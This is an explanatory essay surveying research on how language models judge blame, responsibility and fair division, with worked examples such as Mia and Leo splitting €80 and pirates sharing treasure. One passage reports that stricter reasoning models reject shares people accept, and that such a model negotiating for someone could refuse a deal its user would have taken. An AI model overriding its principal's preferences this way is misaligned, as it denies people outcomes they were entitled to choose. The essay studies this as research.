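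The best model, Grok 4.3, chose the same rating as two psychology experts 58% of the time. Its ranking of the people in each case correlated with the experts' at 0.63. Most models matched the experts' exact ratings more closely for responsibility than for blame, but matched their rankings more closely for blame. They often agreed with the experts about who was more to blame but not about how much. The researchers kept only questions on which both experts had agreed, so the models' disagreement with them is unlikely to come from cases the experts found hard.

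The researchers also searched the activations of five small models for a direction representing whether someone had a duty to prevent the harm. Shifting the activations along this direction raised the models' ratings of responsibility and blame, and shifting them the opposite way lowered the ratings, so duty affects these models' judgments as expected. But the researchers didn't vary the number of wrongdoers while keeping each person's conduct the same, so the results can't show whether a model blames a soldier less when nine others fire beside him.

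*LEGO* (2026) describes a legal question that uses the language of burden to ask about shared responsibility. A user who had been in a group fight asked several AI systems whether they had to "bear all the compensation alone". The relevant Chinese law makes people who jointly injure someone jointly and severally liable. One system instead cited a rule on how business partners share debts, which has nothing to do with fights. The developers' own system found one of the two relevant rules, along with one on recovering money from the others who are liable, and scored 9, while the other five systems scored between 1 and 6. The developers chose to present this single case, so it is weak evidence of how often such mistakes occur.

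Models can also share a task with each other. In human teams, people tend to put in less effort as the team grows, which psychologists call social loafing. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar effect in language models, which reason less independently under pressure from their peers. This is evidence about how models behave in groups, but a model that puts in less effort could still correctly judge that adding a colleague doesn't reduce anyone's duty.

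### Level ground, scales and accounts

When people use "balance" to mean fairness, the metaphor has at least three sources, one of which is level ground. In *Spatial Subsystem of Moral Metaphors*, Yu, Wang and He (2016) collected English phrases such as "on the level", "evenhanded" and "a level playing field", and found that Chinese also uses levelness for fairness, though it has no common equivalent of "a level playing field". Fairness in this sense means that both teams play under the same conditions, even if one wins 5–0.

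A pair of scales compares amounts instead. Yu, Wang and He also found pictures of scales on which money outweighs ethics, where the tilt stands for a loss of moral balance. They caution that phrases alone can't prove that people think in these metaphors. Pictures can't prove it either, since an artist can draw a familiar figure of speech without thinking in it.

An account adds a history of who owes what. In Lakoff's moral accounting, helping someone gives them something of positive value, and harming them gives them something of negative value. It also holds that people should give others good things rather than bad ones and that they should pay their debts. These two principles agree when someone returns a favour but conflict over how to respond to harm. In an invented example, Ana deliberately breaks Ben's €200 window.

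| What happens next | Ana's loss | Ben's loss | Does Ben harm Ana? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €0 | €200 | No |
| Retribution: Ben breaks Ana's €200 window | €200 | €200 | Yes |
| Revenge, in Lakoff's sense: Ben takes €200 from Ana | €200 | €0 | Yes |
| Restitution: Ana pays Ben €200 | €200 | €0 | No |

Ben can avoid doing harm by doing nothing, but that leaves the debt unsettled, and breaking Ana's window would settle it only by doing harm. Restitution settles the debt without further harm, though Lakoff notes that full restitution is often impossible. Retribution, revenge and restitution all restore balance, so a model needs more than the idea of balance to choose among them. Revenge and restitution even leave Ana and Ben with the same losses, yet most people would see a difference between Ben taking the money from Ana and receiving it from her.

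No study seems to have directly tested how models choose between retribution and compensation when either would settle the account. The nearest evidence concerns patients whose drinking, smoking, drug use or diet harmed their health. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models and people agreed closely on how responsible such patients were for their behaviour. Models that reason before answering also agreed with people about responsibility for the resulting disease and for a loss of care, while other models assigned patients less responsibility for both. All the models judged patients more leniently if they had given up the habit. Simple accounting wouldn't predict this, because giving up smoking doesn't repay anyone for care already used.

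### Dividing 80 between two people

These ideas conflict in another invented case. Mia works six hours and Leo works two, and together they earn €80. Equal pay per hour would be €80 ÷ 8, or €10.

| Rule | Mia | Leo | Why it could seem fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | €40 | €40 | Both get the same amount |
| Equal pay per hour | €60 | €20 | Pay matches work |
| Equal pay per hour, then settle a €15 debt from Mia to Leo | €45 | €35 | Nobody owes anything afterwards |
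| Need, if Leo has to buy medicine for €50 | €30 | €50 | Leo can afford his medicine |

Someone could call either of the first two divisions balanced. Even physical balance doesn't require equal weights, since a 60-kilogram person can balance a 20-kilogram child on a seesaw by sitting a third as far from the middle. Whether the ground was level depends instead on whether Leo had the chance to work six hours. Luck matters too. *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025) treats a person's idea of fairness as a rule for dividing two workers' earnings, given how much chance determined those earnings. Someone who accepts €60 and €20 because Mia worked longer may reject the same division if a coin toss decided it.

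The metaphor therefore can't determine which division is fair. A sensible adviser would first ask what Mia and Leo had agreed. If they had no agreement, the adviser would say which rule the recommended division follows and why.

### Which divisions do models choose?

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) gave four models from 2024 a set of division problems that people had answered in a 2007 study by Herreiner and Puppe. In one problem, three people have to share three items and 5 units of money. The table shows how much each person values each item.

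| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Second person | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Third person | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Suppose each person gets the item with their own number, so that their shares are worth 45, 40 and 45 to them. Giving the money to the second person makes all three shares worth 45, but the third person would still prefer item 1, which they value at 50. Giving the money to the third person instead raises their share to 50 and removes the envy, but leaves the second person with 40. Equal outcomes and freedom from envy are both reasonable ideas of fairness, and here they conflict.

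People proposed the equal outcome in 55% of their answers. GPT-4o proposed it in 8% and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B never did. People chose the envy-free division with no waste 13% of the time and Gemini chose it 4% of the time, while the other models never did. Across all the problems, the models mostly chose efficient divisions, in which nobody could gain without someone else losing, even when the outcomes were very unequal.

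Some models may have failed to find the equal division rather than rejected it. When Hosseini and Khanna offered a menu of four or five divisions, GPT-4o chose the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude chose it more than 70% of the time in all but one. Gemini and Llama almost never chose it, so difficulty finding it can't fully explain their results. The models' explanations suggest that they often gave each item in turn to whoever valued it most, which rarely leads to equal outcomes. Dividing €80 takes much less searching, so these results are a poor guide to what the same models would recommend for Mia and Leo.

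### Are newer models too strict?

Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, tested later models, including GPT-5.6-Terra, on whether they would accept a share themselves. Each model took the place of 150 people who had answered questions about four pirates dividing ten pieces of treasure. In one example, the whole treasure is worth $236 to the pirate in question, who receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73. The share is proportional if

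value of the share ≥ value of everything ÷ number of people

A quarter of $236 is $59, so this share passes. An allocation is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's share to their own. Whole items often can't be divided so neatly, so economists also use weaker standards. One of these allows envy if removing a single item from the other person's share would end it.

Models and people ranked these standards in much the same order, but most models were stricter. About half the time, people accepted shares that met only a weaker standard, while the most advanced reasoning models almost never did. GPT-5.6-Terra gave the same answer as the matching person 61% of the time, less often than the much smaller Phi-4 (67%). Han and colleagues point out that a strict model negotiating for someone could reject a deal that the person would have accepted.

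The form of the question also mattered. Some participants said whether their share was acceptable, and others chose whether to keep it or swap with another pirate. The researchers counted keeping the share as judging it fair.

| | Found the share acceptable | Kept the share |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4 | 63% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 46% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 30% | 26% |

A person can want a better share without thinking their own is unfair, so the two questions measure different things. People's answers reflect that difference, while GPT-5.6-Terra's hardly do. It may reject a share as unacceptable whenever it can see a better one. When the models could see what every pirate wanted, they accepted over 80% of the available swaps that would leave neither side worse off, compared with less than half for people. But some people made swaps that helped another pirate and left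 themselves worse off, which most of the models never did.

Han and colleagues' problems leave out need and merit, so they don't test how a model would weigh Leo's medicine against Mia's hours. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with 208 dilemmas about patients with rare diseases. All 11 models favoured justice over other medical values, and the researchers conclude that the models prefer equal distribution to meeting the greatest need. However, the study defines equality by whether an expensive therapy is justifiable when it uses a disproportionate share of the budget. A model might therefore refuse a $2 million treatment because of its price, not because it prefers equal distribution. The study also has no human answers for comparison.

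### Does calling a division "balanced" change the answer?

No published experiment seems to test whether words such as "balanced" or "even" change how a model divides something. In the closest test, Han and colleagues replaced "acceptable" with "fair" and found that models approved of fewer shares, though the effect was smaller for advanced reasoning models. Approval also fell when the question referred to the whole "allocation" instead of the pirate's own "share". These changes are partly reasonable, since a share can be acceptable without being fair, and a pirate can be content with his share while thinking the whole allocation unjust.

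*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) describes adding the instruction "You must be fair" to prompts for models that distribute resources. The added text also included a threat of dismissal or a promise of a stronger position as mayor, so any change in the models' decisions could come from the threat or promise rather than from the word "fair".

The case of Mia and Leo would allow a cleaner test, in which researchers ask for a "fair", "balanced" or "even" division of the €80 and change nothing else. "Even" should move a model towards €40 each, because an even split in English is an equal one. "Balanced" doesn't require equal shares, so a model that switched from €60 and €20 to equal shares because of that word would probably be following the image of the level pans of a scale. The researchers would also need neutral rewordings as a control, like those that *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025)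 uses for games in which one player decides how to split money with another. Without them, researchers could mistake a model's ordinary instability for an effect of the word. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) found that three small models contradicted themselves in up to 78% of comparisons between answers to closely related versions of a dilemma.

None of these experiments had models divide chores, a task that involves both burden and balance. Suppose Mia and Leo have to carry 80 kilograms of books upstairs, and Mia can comfortably lift three times as much as Leo. Carrying 40 kilograms each would balance the weights, while giving Mia 60 and Leo 20 would come closer to balancing the strain. A model can calculate both splits from the description. To choose between them, it has to take into account that people usually care more about how hard the work is for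 each person than about how much each person carries, and that Mia may still object if she gets the heavier load every time.
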